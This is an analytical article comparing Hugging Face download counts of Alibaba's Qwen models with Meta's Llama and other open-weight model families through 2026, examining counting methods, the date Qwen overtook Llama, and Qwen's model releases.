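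From August 2025 onwards, they add each month's increase in their own daily readings to the filtered history, without filtering the new data. In their charts, a month's label refers to the total on the first day of that month, so "Aug 25" means downloads up to the end of July 2025.

The change of method matters when comparing Qwen with Llama. By Lambert and Brand's figures, about two thirds of the downloads Llama had by March 2026 came before September 2025, compared with only about a third of Qwen's. More of Llama's total therefore went through the filter, while any later spikes in Qwen's downloads were still counted. It is hard to say how much this helps Qwen. Lambert and Brand give two totals for the tracked models over the whole period, more than 3 billion and 2.04 billion. If the filter explains the difference, it removed about a billion downloads, roughly a third of the larger total.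 The larger total may instead include models that the smaller one leaves out.

Daily readings also depend on accurate all-time totals. The ATOM Report's main series ends in March 2026, three months before anyone reported the falling totals, so that problem probably did not affect it. A later update using the same method across June 2026 would have to deal with negative download counts.

### How far other data support the counts

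Lambert and Brand accept most of the objections to download counts. They write that automated tests, bots and repeated fetching inflate the numbers, especially for small models, and that a large deployment may count as only one download. But they report that all the other usage data they could find are "strongly correlated" with downloads and show the same trends and a similar distribution. If the errors were large enough to make the counts meaningless, an independent measure of usage would be unlikely to correlate with the counts.

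This argument is sensible, and it works for broad trends. Chinese models' shares of downloads, of new derivatives and of text processed by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, all rose sharply in 2025. However, only the OpenRouter measure comes from outside Hugging Face, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejected it as a general measure because OpenRouter's users and choice of models are limited.

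Lambert and Brand also do not give a correlation coefficient, so readers cannot tell how close a relationship they mean by "strongly". Downloads and OpenRouter traffic rank the developers differently. In their own report, DeepSeek, not Qwen, leads on OpenRouter, and one Xiaomi model reached more than a quarter of the open-model traffic there without a matching number of downloads.

Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends download counts for studying trends over time and for relative comparisons, but describes them as less reliable for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. By that standard, a large lead for Qwen over Llama under the same counting rules is fairly good evidence that developers fetch Qwen more. The 700 million figure deserves more caution because it is an absolute number.

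## When Qwen overtook Llama

Qwen passed Llama in total downloads at the end of August 2025, according to a history Lambert and Brand pieced together from Hugging Face's records and their own daily readings. Their September 2025 figures are 325.4 million for Qwen and 323.7 million for Llama. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

### September or October

Lambert and Brand date the overtaking to September, which is compatible with China Daily's (2026) report that Qwen had passed Llama "by October 2025". Lambert and Brand's monthly totals are for the first day of the month, so their September figures include nothing after 31 August. Over the next six months, Qwen gained about 3.4 million downloads a day and Llama about 0.8 million. At those rates, Qwen would have built its lead of 1.7 million in less than a day. Growth was probably slower in August, but if the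 figures are right, Qwen most likely caught up with Llama only in the last few days of August.

The end of August is consistent with "by October", which only sets a latest date. Xinhua, which wrote the China Daily report, may also have relied on someone who read the date off a chart. A gap of 1.7 million is invisible on a chart scaled in hundreds of millions, so the two lines would seem to touch in September and separate only in October, when Qwen was probably tens of millions ahead.

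### From Mistral to Qwen3

Mistral and Meta each led before Qwen did. Lambert and Brand's history begins in November 2023. In its first phase, European models accounted for more than half of the downloads they track, entirely because of two Mistral models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The starting date may favor Mistral slightly because it excludes any downloads from that summer of Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, about two months before Mistral 7B.

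Meta took the lead in downloads with Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand credit a permissive licence and a good range of sizes. Meta's lead was largest in the first quarter of 2025.

By then Qwen was already catching up. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and it first became popular with people who build derivatives. On 1 March 2025 Qwen still had fewer than 97 million downloads, the total for all the Chinese models on Lambert and Brand's list. In April Alibaba released Qwen3 and Meta released Llama 4. Between March and September Qwen gained at least 228 million downloads, more than twice its total in March.

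People were still downloading Llama about 25 million times a month after Qwen passed it. Llama gained 152 million downloads in the following six months, compared with at least 147 million in the six months before. The earlier figure assumes that Llama accounted for all 177 million downloads of American models as of 1 March 2025. That total also includes Google's and Microsoft's models, so Llama may have gained more than 147 million before Qwen passed it, and its pace may have dropped somewhat afterwards.

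Later evidence suggests this continued. Meta's models were downloaded 227 million times in 2026 as of Hugging Face's August report (cited in Fortune, 2026), or about 32 million times a month. That figure may include models other than Llama. At the start of 2026, Interconnects found that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western ones, even though Meta had stopped updating and supporting them.

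Llama's decline was therefore in share. Total downloads of the models Lambert and Brand track grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, from 339 million to 2.04 billion, and Llama accounted for only a small part of the growth.

### Why Llama stopped growing with the market

The usual explanation is that Llama 4 was a disappointment. Lambert and Brand write that after its release Llama's downloads levelled off and its use on hosting services collapsed. Their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes, taken on 23 May 2026, support this. The lists include sixteen Llama models, three of them versions of Llama 2 from 2023, but no Llama 4 models. A year after release, no Llama 4 model had reached four million downloads, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 152.4 million.

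Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026), however, names Llama 4 among the American releases that did attract interest from the community, so its low downloads don't prove that people thought it was bad. Its size is at least as good an explanation. The two Llama 4 models have 109 billion and 400 billion parameters in total, and models with fewer than 10 billion account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Even an excellent model of 109 billion parameters would have had few downloads compared with a small one. Qwen3 included versions from 0.6 billion parameters upwards.

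The timing also weakens the theory a little, because Llama's share of the text processed by OpenRouter peaked in January 2025, three months before Llama 4 came out. DeepSeek released R1 that January, so some of Llama's users may already have been leaving.

Another explanation is that Meta released too little afterwards. *Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes Muse Spark, whose weights Meta kept private, as the company's first AI model in a year. Fortune wrote in August 2026 that Meta's commitment to open weights had "blurred" over the previous year. Meanwhile, Alibaba updated Qwen3 in July 2025 and released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and Lambert and Brand saw Qwen's downloads accelerate with both.

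This would matter because, according to Hugging Face, interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so developers who stop releasing models tend to lose share. Llama 3.1 is an obvious exception, since people were still downloading it in large numbers nearly two years after its release. But Llama's steady 25 million downloads a month look much more like the result of keeping existing users than of winning new ones.

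Frequent releases alone are not enough to win wide adoption. Mistral kept releasing models throughout this period, and Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, yet Lambert and Brand describe the adoption of both as stagnant compared with Qwen's. By spring 2026, OpenAI's handful of GPT-OSS models had more monthly downloads than all of Mistral's models combined.

Licence terms probably mattered less. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about running models at home, called the older Llama licences "janky" and welcomed Meta's switch to Apache 2.0. Many developers share his dislike of custom licences. But Llama also had its own licence in 2024, when it was gaining users quickly, and Lambert and Brand count that licence among its advantages at the time. The licence alone therefore can't explain why Llama later fell behind. The competition, however, had changed.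 DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions, and Hugging Face thinks this made companies readier to put the model straight into their products. Llama's terms may have looked worse once there were good models with simpler licences.

The licence could also have affected the count directly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* notes that Meta makes people accept conditions before downloading Llama from its own pages. People who don't want to do this can often get a copy from another user's page, and the Hub credits that download to the other user. This may explain some of Llama's apparent weakness, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

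Interconnects argues that people choose Chinese models mainly because they are the smartest open models, and that licences are secondary. The best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Downloads followed about seven months later, which fits this explanation. But the model that took the lead on Arena was DeepSeek-V3, which is far too large for most people to run. Its quality explains DeepSeek's popularity better than it explains the millions of downloads of Qwen models a hundredth of its size.

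The best-supported explanation is that most downloads go to small models, and Meta released its last small general-purpose Llama models in September 2024. Anyone who wanted a newer small model had to look elsewhere, and Alibaba had several in every size. It is hard to say how much the quality of Llama 4 contributed, because Meta never released a small version that would have tested this.

### Chinese and American models as groups

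Chinese models as a group passed American ones in late July 2025, about a month before Qwen passed Llama. According to Lambert and Brand, they led by 23 million downloads on 1 August. By March 2026 the Chinese total was 1.15 billion, the American total 723 million and the European total 163 million. In one year the Chinese total had grown almost twelvefold, the American fourfold and the European two and a half times.

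Chinese developers passed American ones in total downloads mostly because Qwen overtook Llama. Qwen accounts for 82% of the Chinese total and Llama for 66% of the American one. Without those two families, American developers would still be ahead, with about 247 million downloads to 208 million. The totals mostly reflect the success of one Chinese company, Alibaba, with DeepSeek a distant second, so they are weak evidence that Chinese developers in general are ahead.

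*Economies of Open Intelligence* found a much narrower Chinese lead. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. The paper covers every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image generators, speech models and small text classifiers, and excludes repeat downloads on the same day.

According to the study, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of all downloads before late 2022, mostly of models that classify text or images or turn them into lists of numbers. After the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own versions, and the big companies' share fell. All companies' models combined went from almost 70% of downloads before 2023 to 37% in 2025, while models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate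 again, this time on Chinese developers. The study calls the years since late 2024 the "Sino-Multimodal Period".

China's lead of 1.3 percentage points in the study is fragile, though. Individual users and international online groups account for 57.6% of the downloads, and the study assigns neither to a country. The largest single developer, the LM Studio community, has 16.4% of downloads and repackages other developers' models, many of them Chinese or American, for home computers. If the study had assigned those copies to the original models' countries, China's lead could have become much larger or disappeared.

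The study also puts Qwen behind DeepSeek, with 4.6% of downloads of these recent models against DeepSeek's 9.6%, whereas Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead. Counting repeat downloads probably explains much of the difference, since it favours small models and Qwen has many small models.

Meta is missing from the study's top ten developers of recent models, so it had less than 2.2%. The study's dates make the comparison with Qwen unfair, so Meta's absence does not independently confirm that Qwen had overtaken Llama. The list excludes Meta's most downloaded model, Llama 3.1, because it came out on 23 July 2024, about a week before the study period begins, but includes Qwen2.5, which came out that September.

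Other published shares are larger. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduced a table from the study's public dashboard. The table gives Chinese models 2.7 billion downloads in 2025, or 44.2%, and American models 1.7 billion, or 27.9%. According to a footnote in the study, the dashboard gives "slightly different results" because it uses public download counts, which include repeats. But the table's percentages imply about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025 alone, nearly three times as many as the study counted over five years. Individual users have 13.9% on the dashboard, compared with 33.8% of the study's recent models, as one would expect if automated systems mostly fetch companies' official models.

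Hugging Face's spring 2026 report gives Chinese models 41% of downloads "in the past year" but doesn't state an American share. *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, puts the American share at 36.5% and dates both figures to the twelve months from February 2025. The spring report doesn't specify which models it includes. The 41% probably covers only models less than a year old, because Hugging Face's January article on DeepSeek used that limit in a similar comparison.

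The table shows how much the answer depends on what is counted.

| Source | Period | Models covered | Repeat downloads | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | June 2020 to September 2025 | All kinds, in their first year | Removed within a day | 6.3% | 27.5% |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds, created in that period | Removed within a day | 17.1% | 15.8% |
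| The Decoder | 2025 | All kinds, in their first year | Included | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | February 2025 to February 2026 | Probably those under a year old | Not stated | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | November 2023 to February 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Included | 56% | 35% |

China is ahead in every row except the first, which covers all types of model over more than five years. American developers built a large lead in the early years with models such as Google's BERT, which dates from 2018 and mainly helps other programs analyse text. Hugging Face's spring report also states that China has passed the United States in "overall downloads". That phrase probably refers to recent models again, since it could hardly cover all downloads since 2020 unless the balance between the two countries had shifted enormously within half a year.

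Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report found that Chinese models still held most of the places among the site's most popular open models, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article's examples are numbers of likes, which measure attention rather than downloads.

### A conflicting count from AI World

The numbers hardest to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's come from AI World, a data site whose charts Hugging Face uses in its reports. In *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) reported more than 750 million downloads for the smaller Qwen2.5 models in 2025 alone, and more than 500 million for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. That Llama figure exceeds Lambert and Brand's total for all Llama models.

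The conflict looks different in The Decoder's report because it shortened the description of the figures. It gave the 2025 download totals as 750 million for "Alibaba's Qwen models" and 500 million for Meta's Llama models. The original figures cover only one generation of Qwen, up to 7 billion parameters, and two generations of Llama, so AI World's totals for the full families must be higher.

Data cleaning is one possible cause. AI World used the public dashboard. Both its total and Lambert and Brand's include repeat downloads, but Lambert and Brand's filter may have removed surges in the first half of the year that AI World still counts.

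The lists of most downloaded models from May 2026 make it possible to check whether this is enough. Their counts appear to be the plain totals from the Hub, without the filter. Eight Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters are on the lists:

| Model | Downloads by 23 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 175.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 133.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 89.4 million |
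| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 80.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 64.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 42.9 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.1 million |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B-Instruct | 13.9 million |

Together they have 620.7 million downloads, which is less than AI World's figure even though it includes late 2024 and almost five months of 2026. Alibaba released many other small Qwen2.5 models, including base models, versions for mathematics and quantised copies, none of which had enough downloads to make the lists. A few dozen of them could perhaps account for the difference. AI World may also have included a Qwen3 model by mistake. It describes the Qwen2.5 models as starting at 0.6 billion parameters, which is the size of the smallest Qwen3 model, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model has 0.5 billion.

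Llama is a better test because Meta released far fewer models. Eight Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models are on the lists, with 379.4 million downloads in total. Six other main models from these two generations are missing, so each must have fewer downloads than the tenth model in its size class. Even if all six had only just missed the lists, the total would be about 475 million. That is still less than the 500 million AI World reported for 2025 alone, even though it includes downloads from before and after that year. Meta's safety filters and quantised versions might add some, but they would have to be surprisingly popular to close the gap.

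If the counts are unfiltered, the filter can't be the reason. AI World's numbers therefore probably include more than the companies' own models, most likely copies made by other people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits a copy's downloads to the original model in some of its results. If AI World took its numbers from a version of the data that does the same, thousands of quantised and fine-tuned copies would count towards Llama and Qwen. Praas and colleagues don't explain how they treated copies, so this is a guess.

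Praas and colleagues write that their ranking counts downloads only up to one year after a model's release. If this limit also applies to the 750 million and 500 million figures, most of the Qwen2.5 downloads must have happened between January and September, and the conflict with Lambert and Brand is even larger. The limit would also put Llama at a small disadvantage, since Llama 3.1 is two months older than the first Qwen2.5 models.

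AI World's count still puts Qwen ahead of Llama in 2025, by about three to two. The two sources differ widely on the number of downloads, but both show more for Qwen that year.

### How far the date could move

A lead of 1.7 million on a total of 324 million is about half a percent. Almost any change of method could have moved the date Qwen overtook Llama by some weeks. Lambert and Brand stopped filtering their data only weeks before it happened, so nearly all of both totals on 1 September had gone through the filter. If the filter removed 1% more from Llama than from Qwen, Llama was actually still ahead that day. The missing months before November 2023 could have the same effect, since Llama 2 was already popular and Qwen had only just appeared.

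It would take a much larger error to move the overtaking into 2026. On Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had between 635 and 701 million downloads on 1 January, and Llama had about 425 million if its monthly downloads were steady. The count would have to be missing over 200 million more downloads for Llama than for Qwen. This isn't impossible, given how much the filter may have removed, but nothing in the published data suggests that it removed far more downloads for Llama than for Qwen.

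The most serious objection is that AI CERTs reported 1.2 billion Llama downloads by April 2025. If that figure and Alibaba's January total for Qwen were counted the same way, Llama would still have been ahead when the Qwen team told Xinhua otherwise. But they were probably counted differently. The Llama figure is several times what Lambert and Brand found for the same date. Downloads from Meta's own Hugging Face pages can't easily explain so large a difference, so the figure may include copies by other people or downloads from other sites. Nobody has published a running total for both families on such a broad count, so it is unknown when Qwen overtook Llama on that basis.

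By August 2026, the choice of count no longer mattered much. Hugging Face had recorded 2.045 billion Qwen downloads since January, as TNW reported, and 227 million for Meta. Even if Llama had 1.2 billion downloads in April 2025, it would have needed roughly 600 million more by the end of that year for its all-time total to match Qwen's downloads from the first seven months of 2026 alone.

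## The December 2025 comparison and the rankings of 2026

Llama's running total includes downloads from 2023, when Qwen had barely started, so figures for a single month are a better guide to what people were choosing at the time. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen had 87.5 million downloads in December 2025, about 1.4 times the combined 61.3 million for Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Moonshot and MiniMax.

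China Daily called these developers the "next eight most popular models", even though Google and Microsoft are not among them.

### Where Google and Microsoft belong

Most of the 61.3 million downloads came from a few of the eight. Llama was gaining about 25 million downloads a month in this period and DeepSeek about 14 million, which leaves roughly 22 million for the other six. OpenAI and Mistral probably had most of that. Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are Chinese companies known for very large models, which few people can run. Interconnects wrote that the downloads of new developers like these tend to look like "a rounding error". Including them makes the comparison more impressive but adds little to the total Qwen had to beat.

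Interconnects also wrote that Qwen had outnumbered "literally every other organization we're tracking combined". The eight can't be all the other organisations it tracks, since Lambert and Brand's list of tracked models includes Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi. They also count both companies among the leading open model organisations.

Nobody seems to have published a December total for Google, but Lambert and Brand's other figures give some idea of it. By 23 May 2026, fourteen months after the release of Gemma 3, two versions of it, gemma-3-1b-it and gemma-3-12b-it, had 53.7 million downloads, or almost 4 million a month. Nvidia's language models also averaged about 4 million a month between August 2025 and late March 2026. Since two Google models were downloaded about as often as Nvidia's whole range, an actual list of the next eight would almost certainly have included Google. Microsoft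 is harder to place. Its two Florence-2 models, which describe images, had 32.6 million downloads by the same date in May, but they had been out for longer than Gemma 3.

Google and Microsoft together would have needed 26.2 million downloads in December to bring the rivals level with Qwen. Between November 2023 and the end of February 2026, all American models other than Llama had about 247 million downloads. OpenAI, Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM account for up to 133 million of these, depending on how many of their downloads came in March. That leaves very roughly 115 to 130 million for Google, Microsoft and every other American developer over 28 months. Google and Microsoft are unlikely to have received a fifth of that in December alone.

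So the label was wrong, but a better list would probably have given the same result. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen most likely had more downloads that month than all ten developers combined.

The lead depended on a handful of models, though. Interconnects found that the five most downloaded Qwen3 models had more downloads in December than OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, which implies at least about 22 million. Without those five, Qwen would have been roughly level with its eight rivals combined, although this comparison is unfair because it removes popular models only from Qwen. But all five are small, and automated tests inflate the counts of small models the most, so the true ratio could be noticeably higher or lower than 1.4.

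### From December to February

The gap was much wider by February 2026, when Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million downloads for Qwen and 71.2 million for the eight rivals, a ratio of 2.2. Qwen's monthly downloads had risen by 76% since December and the rivals' by 16%, although February was three days shorter.

Lambert and Brand warn that Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 in February may exaggerate the gap, but their figures suggest that the release had a fairly small direct effect. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after it came out, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 2.1 million after 14 days. Even if Alibaba had released ten models on 1 February and each had gained 2.4 million downloads by the end of the month, they would have added 24 million. Qwen's monthly downloads rose by 66 million, so most of the increase must have come from models that were already available.

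The release could still have helped indirectly, by drawing people to the family or prompting software developers to run more tests on all Qwen models. A few automated systems may also have begun fetching an older Qwen model very often. Monthly totals don't show which of these happened. February is therefore decent evidence that Qwen's lead was growing, but one month isn't enough to show that 2.2 had become typical.

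### Hugging Face's figures for 2026

Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, nearly five times Google's 418 million and nine times Meta's 227 million. All three figures come from Hugging Face's summer report. The Qwen figure is taken from 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, an article on a Chinese financial news site that cites the report, and the Google and Meta figures are taken from Rai, who also cites it.

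Google was well ahead of Meta, which makes Google's absence from the December list look even odder. But Hugging Face's figures can't be combined with Lambert and Brand's December count, because Hugging Face's are much higher for everyone. Its report gives Qwen an average of 292 million downloads a month, over three times the 87.5 million that Lambert and Brand counted for December. Adding the report's monthly average for Google, about 60 million, to the eight rivals' 61.3 million would give about 121 million and make Qwen appear to have lost in December.

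Growth during 2026 explains part of that difference. The rest probably comes from Lambert and Brand's narrower selection of models, since Hugging Face seems to count everything a developer has published. Google in particular has spent years releasing models that classify text or images. Some of its 418 million downloads are probably of those models, so Qwen's lead over Gemma alone may be larger than five to one.

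Qwen's lead is smaller, however, among people who run models at home. 华尔街见闻 reports about 39.6 million monthly downloads of Qwen models in GGUF, the format most of these people use. That is nearly twice as many as for Gemma and more than five times as many as for Llama. There is less reason to use GGUF files in automated tests on rented servers, so these figures may be closer to what individuals choose. If so, Gemma is a more serious rival than it appears from the overall totals.

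### A family, not a single model

No single Qwen model comes close to being the most downloaded on Hugging Face, although Rai wrote that Alibaba's models had become "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model" and other outlets used similar words.

The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads between January and July 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. That is about three quarters as many as the several hundred Qwen models combined. The most downloaded model on any of Lambert and Brand's lists, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, had 206.8 million downloads from its release to 23 May 2026, fewer than the embedding model's average of 221 million a month.

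None of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and thirteen of them date from 2022. Newer models had less time to collect downloads, but that can't be the whole reason, because the ranking counts only downloads made in 2026 and some of the newer models were available for most of that period. People also have good reason to keep an old embedding model, which is much harder to replace than a chatbot. Switching means recalculating the list of numbers that represents each stored document, because lists from different models are not comparable.

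Hugging Face also compared downloads with likes. Only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. The embedding model had 5,156 likes, or one for every 300,000 downloads that year. Kimi K3, a very large model that Moonshot released in July, had one for every 60 downloads. Hugging Face says this is because people give a model likes when it is new and widely discussed, while most downloads come from software that already uses the model. An article that calls a model the "most popular" on the site is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

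Downloads are also extremely concentrated, with 1.5% of the site's model repositories (about 44,000 of 2.96 million) receiving 99.2% of them. The summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while Hugging Face's spring report had put that share at about half. The site gained some 530,000 repositories in the first seven months of the year, too few to explain the change even if nobody had downloaded any of them, so the two reports must have counted differently. On either figure, a model's presence on the site is no evidence that people use it, and a family can have hundreds of models without many downloads. Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD each published over 200 new repositories in those seven months, far more than anyone else, and many of the models were tuned to run well on the companies' own chips. Neither company came near Qwen's total downloads.

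Qwen's share of downloads across the whole site is much smaller than the comparisons with Meta suggest. Friedman's count of the 3,000 most popular models implies about 2.8 billion downloads in July 2026. Qwen's monthly average of 292 million is about a tenth of that.

Qwen may not even have come first among all publishers. Sentence Transformers, the group behind all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has several other widely used embedding models. If those models added just under 500 million downloads between January and July, the group was ahead of Alibaba. It would be odd to call its collection a rival to Qwen, since hardly anyone chooses between a chatbot and an embedding model. But the January claim was that Qwen was the most popular "open-source AI system worldwide", with no mention of language models. That is defensible only if "system" means a family of language models.

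### Qwen's share by September

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an October article on a site written by AI models, is the most recent comparison of developers. It uses a public daily history of Hugging Face's 30-day download counts and credits downloads of copies and fine-tuned versions to the original model's developer. By this count, Qwen's share of language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026, when Meta's share was 4.6%.

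The article is machine-written, so its figures need checking. The site gives Meta 40.8 million downloads in September, or 4.6% of the total. That implies about 890 million downloads for all language models and, at 51%, about 450 million for Qwen. According to the site, 38% of Qwen's downloads were of copies on other people's accounts, which would leave about 280 million for Alibaba's own pages. This is close to the average of 292 million in Hugging Face's report. The two counts cover slightly different models and months, so they should not match exactly, but they are close enough to make Qwen's 51% share believable.

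If these shares are right, Interconnects' January headline that Qwen had received more downloads in December than "roughly the rest of the open ecosystem" was premature. Qwen had 29% of language-model downloads in September 2025 and is unlikely to have reached half by December. It could still receive more than the eight developers chosen for the comparison combined, because so many downloads went to others, including Google, Microsoft and hundreds of small developers. By September 2026 the headline had become narrowly true.

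The same figures suggest that Meta had started to lose downloads as well as share. Its count fell by 19% in a year, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, while the total for all language models almost tripled.

| Period | Qwen | Compared with | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 87.5 million | Eight developers: 61.3 million | 1.4 | Lambert and Brand |
| February 2026 | 153.6 million | Eight developers: 71.2 million | 2.2 | Lambert and Brand |
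| January–July 2026 | 2,045 million | Google: 418 million | 4.9 | 华尔街见闻, Rai |
| January–July 2026 | 2,045 million | Meta: 227 million | 9.0 | 华尔街见闻, Rai |
| September 2026 | About 450 million | All other developers: about 440 million | 1.0 | The Stochastic Parrot |

The ratios in the table do not form a trend because the rivals change from row to row. Only the first two ratios are directly comparable.

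Hugging Face's autumn report, published on 30 November 2026, adds little about the lead in downloads because it seems to rank popular models by likes. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B got more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site, and almost 19,000 in under three months. Those likes don't show that Qwen was still the most downloaded family in November, although a lead as large as September's could hardly have disappeared in two months.

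### American competition

American companies released several open-weight models in the second half of 2026, including two aimed at people who run models on their own computers. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning a day later. Both have about 30 billion parameters, and a quantised Muse Glimmer takes up less than 20 gigabytes.

By the time of the autumn report, Muse Glimmer had 1.25 million downloads and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million, according to 凤凰网. Earlier in the year, the whole Qwen family had averaged 1.25 million downloads about every three hours. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a single model of about the same size, is a fairer comparison. It reached 2.1 million downloads in two weeks, while Nemotron took three and a half months to reach 2.44 million. Lambert and Brand's figure for the Qwen model may combine several file formats, which would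 raise it slightly, but not enough to explain the difference.

Inkling-2-Mini, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, got 6,921 likes in 13 days, faster than any earlier Western model, and reached 17th place in Hugging Face's popularity ranking.

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models from 2025 have the most downloads of any recent American releases. They had 106.1 million by 23 May 2026, which shows that a developer can win a large following with very few models. Qwen averaged that many downloads every eleven days between January and July. To catch up, a rival would need either dozens of successful models or one small model that programmers build into a wide range of software.

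Amazon released an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026, too late for any of these counts. Later comparisons should be easier than January's because in August Interconnects opened a free dashboard that shows downloads by country and developer and updates daily (*Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*). Before that, it updated its charts only occasionally, and anyone who wanted figures for a particular month had to wait for the next update.

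## Which Qwen models are downloaded

Most Qwen downloads are of small models, many of them old. Lambert and Brand listed the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes on 23 May 2026, and Alibaba had made 27 of the 70. Two thirds of those 27 models' downloads were of models with 5 billion parameters or fewer, and more than half were of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024 and followed with a new generation seven months later.

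### The line-up to December 2026

Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models have only a version number after the name. "Coder" marks a model for programming, and "VL" (vision-language) marks one that accepts images as well as text. The table lists the main open-weight releases.

| Release | Date | Sizes | Licence | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Apache 2.0, except 3B and 72B | 18 trillion tokens of training data, up from 7 trillion; 29 languages |
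| Qwen2.5-Coder | Autumn 2024 | 0.5B to 32B | Apache 2.0, except 3B | Programming |
| Qwen2.5-VL | From January 2025 | 3B, 7B, 32B, 72B | Apache 2.0, except 3B and 72B | Images and video |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | Apache 2.0 | 119 languages; a switch between thinking and direct answers |
| Qwen3-Embedding | June 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Apache 2.0 | Search in over 100 languages |
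| Qwen3 updates ("2507") | From July 2025 | 4B, 30B-A3B, 235B-A22B | Apache 2.0 | Separate models for thinking and direct answers |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 30B-A3B, 480B-A35B | Apache 2.0 | Longer programming tasks |
| Qwen3-VL | Autumn 2025 | 2B to 235B-A22B | Apache 2.0 | Reads text in images in 32 languages |
| Qwen3.5 | From February 2026 | 0.8B to 397B-A17B | Apache 2.0 | Image input in every model |
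| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 27B, 125B-A6B, 2.4T-A95B | Apache 2.0 for 27B, custom for the largest | Long tasks with many steps |
| Qwen4 | December 2026 | 35B-A3B | Apache 2.0 | Input of over a million tokens |

Each row covers many repositories. According to the Qwen team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba published every size of Qwen2.5 as a base model and an instruction-tuned model, along with quantised copies, for a total of more than 100 models. The team also brought back the 3B, 14B and 32B sizes, which Qwen2 lacked, because they suited people with limited hardware and few other developers offered them. By May 2026 the instruction-tuned models in those three sizes had 149.2 million downloads, although many of the people who downloaded them would presumably have chosen another size if these had not been available.

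Qwen3.5 merged the text and vision lines. Alibaba released the first model in mid-February 2026, with 397 billion parameters and a size of 807 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.5*). The full set has eight models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*. Codersera (2026), a software firm's blog, reports that the smallest has 0.8 billion parameters and that all the models use the Apache 2.0 licence.

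In late August Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters at a time. Constantin (2026) explained in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* that the model previewed the next generation's design. Alibaba released Qwen4 on 16 November but kept the flagship closed, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The same day, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *阿里正式发布Qwen4* that small and medium-sized models would follow with open weights.

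The first was Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December. It accepts text, images and video, and users can choose among four levels of reasoning or turn reasoning off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Qwen's page for the model lists 57 billion parameters instead of the 35 billion in its name, probably because the name leaves out a large table of word sequences and a component that predicts several tokens at once. At 16 bits per parameter, the download is 114 gigabytes instead of 70.

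### How Alibaba built Qwen3

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for Qwen2.5. Earlier Qwen models supplied a good part of this text, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen2.5-VL extracted text from many PDF-like documents, and Qwen2.5 cleaned it up. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions also wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

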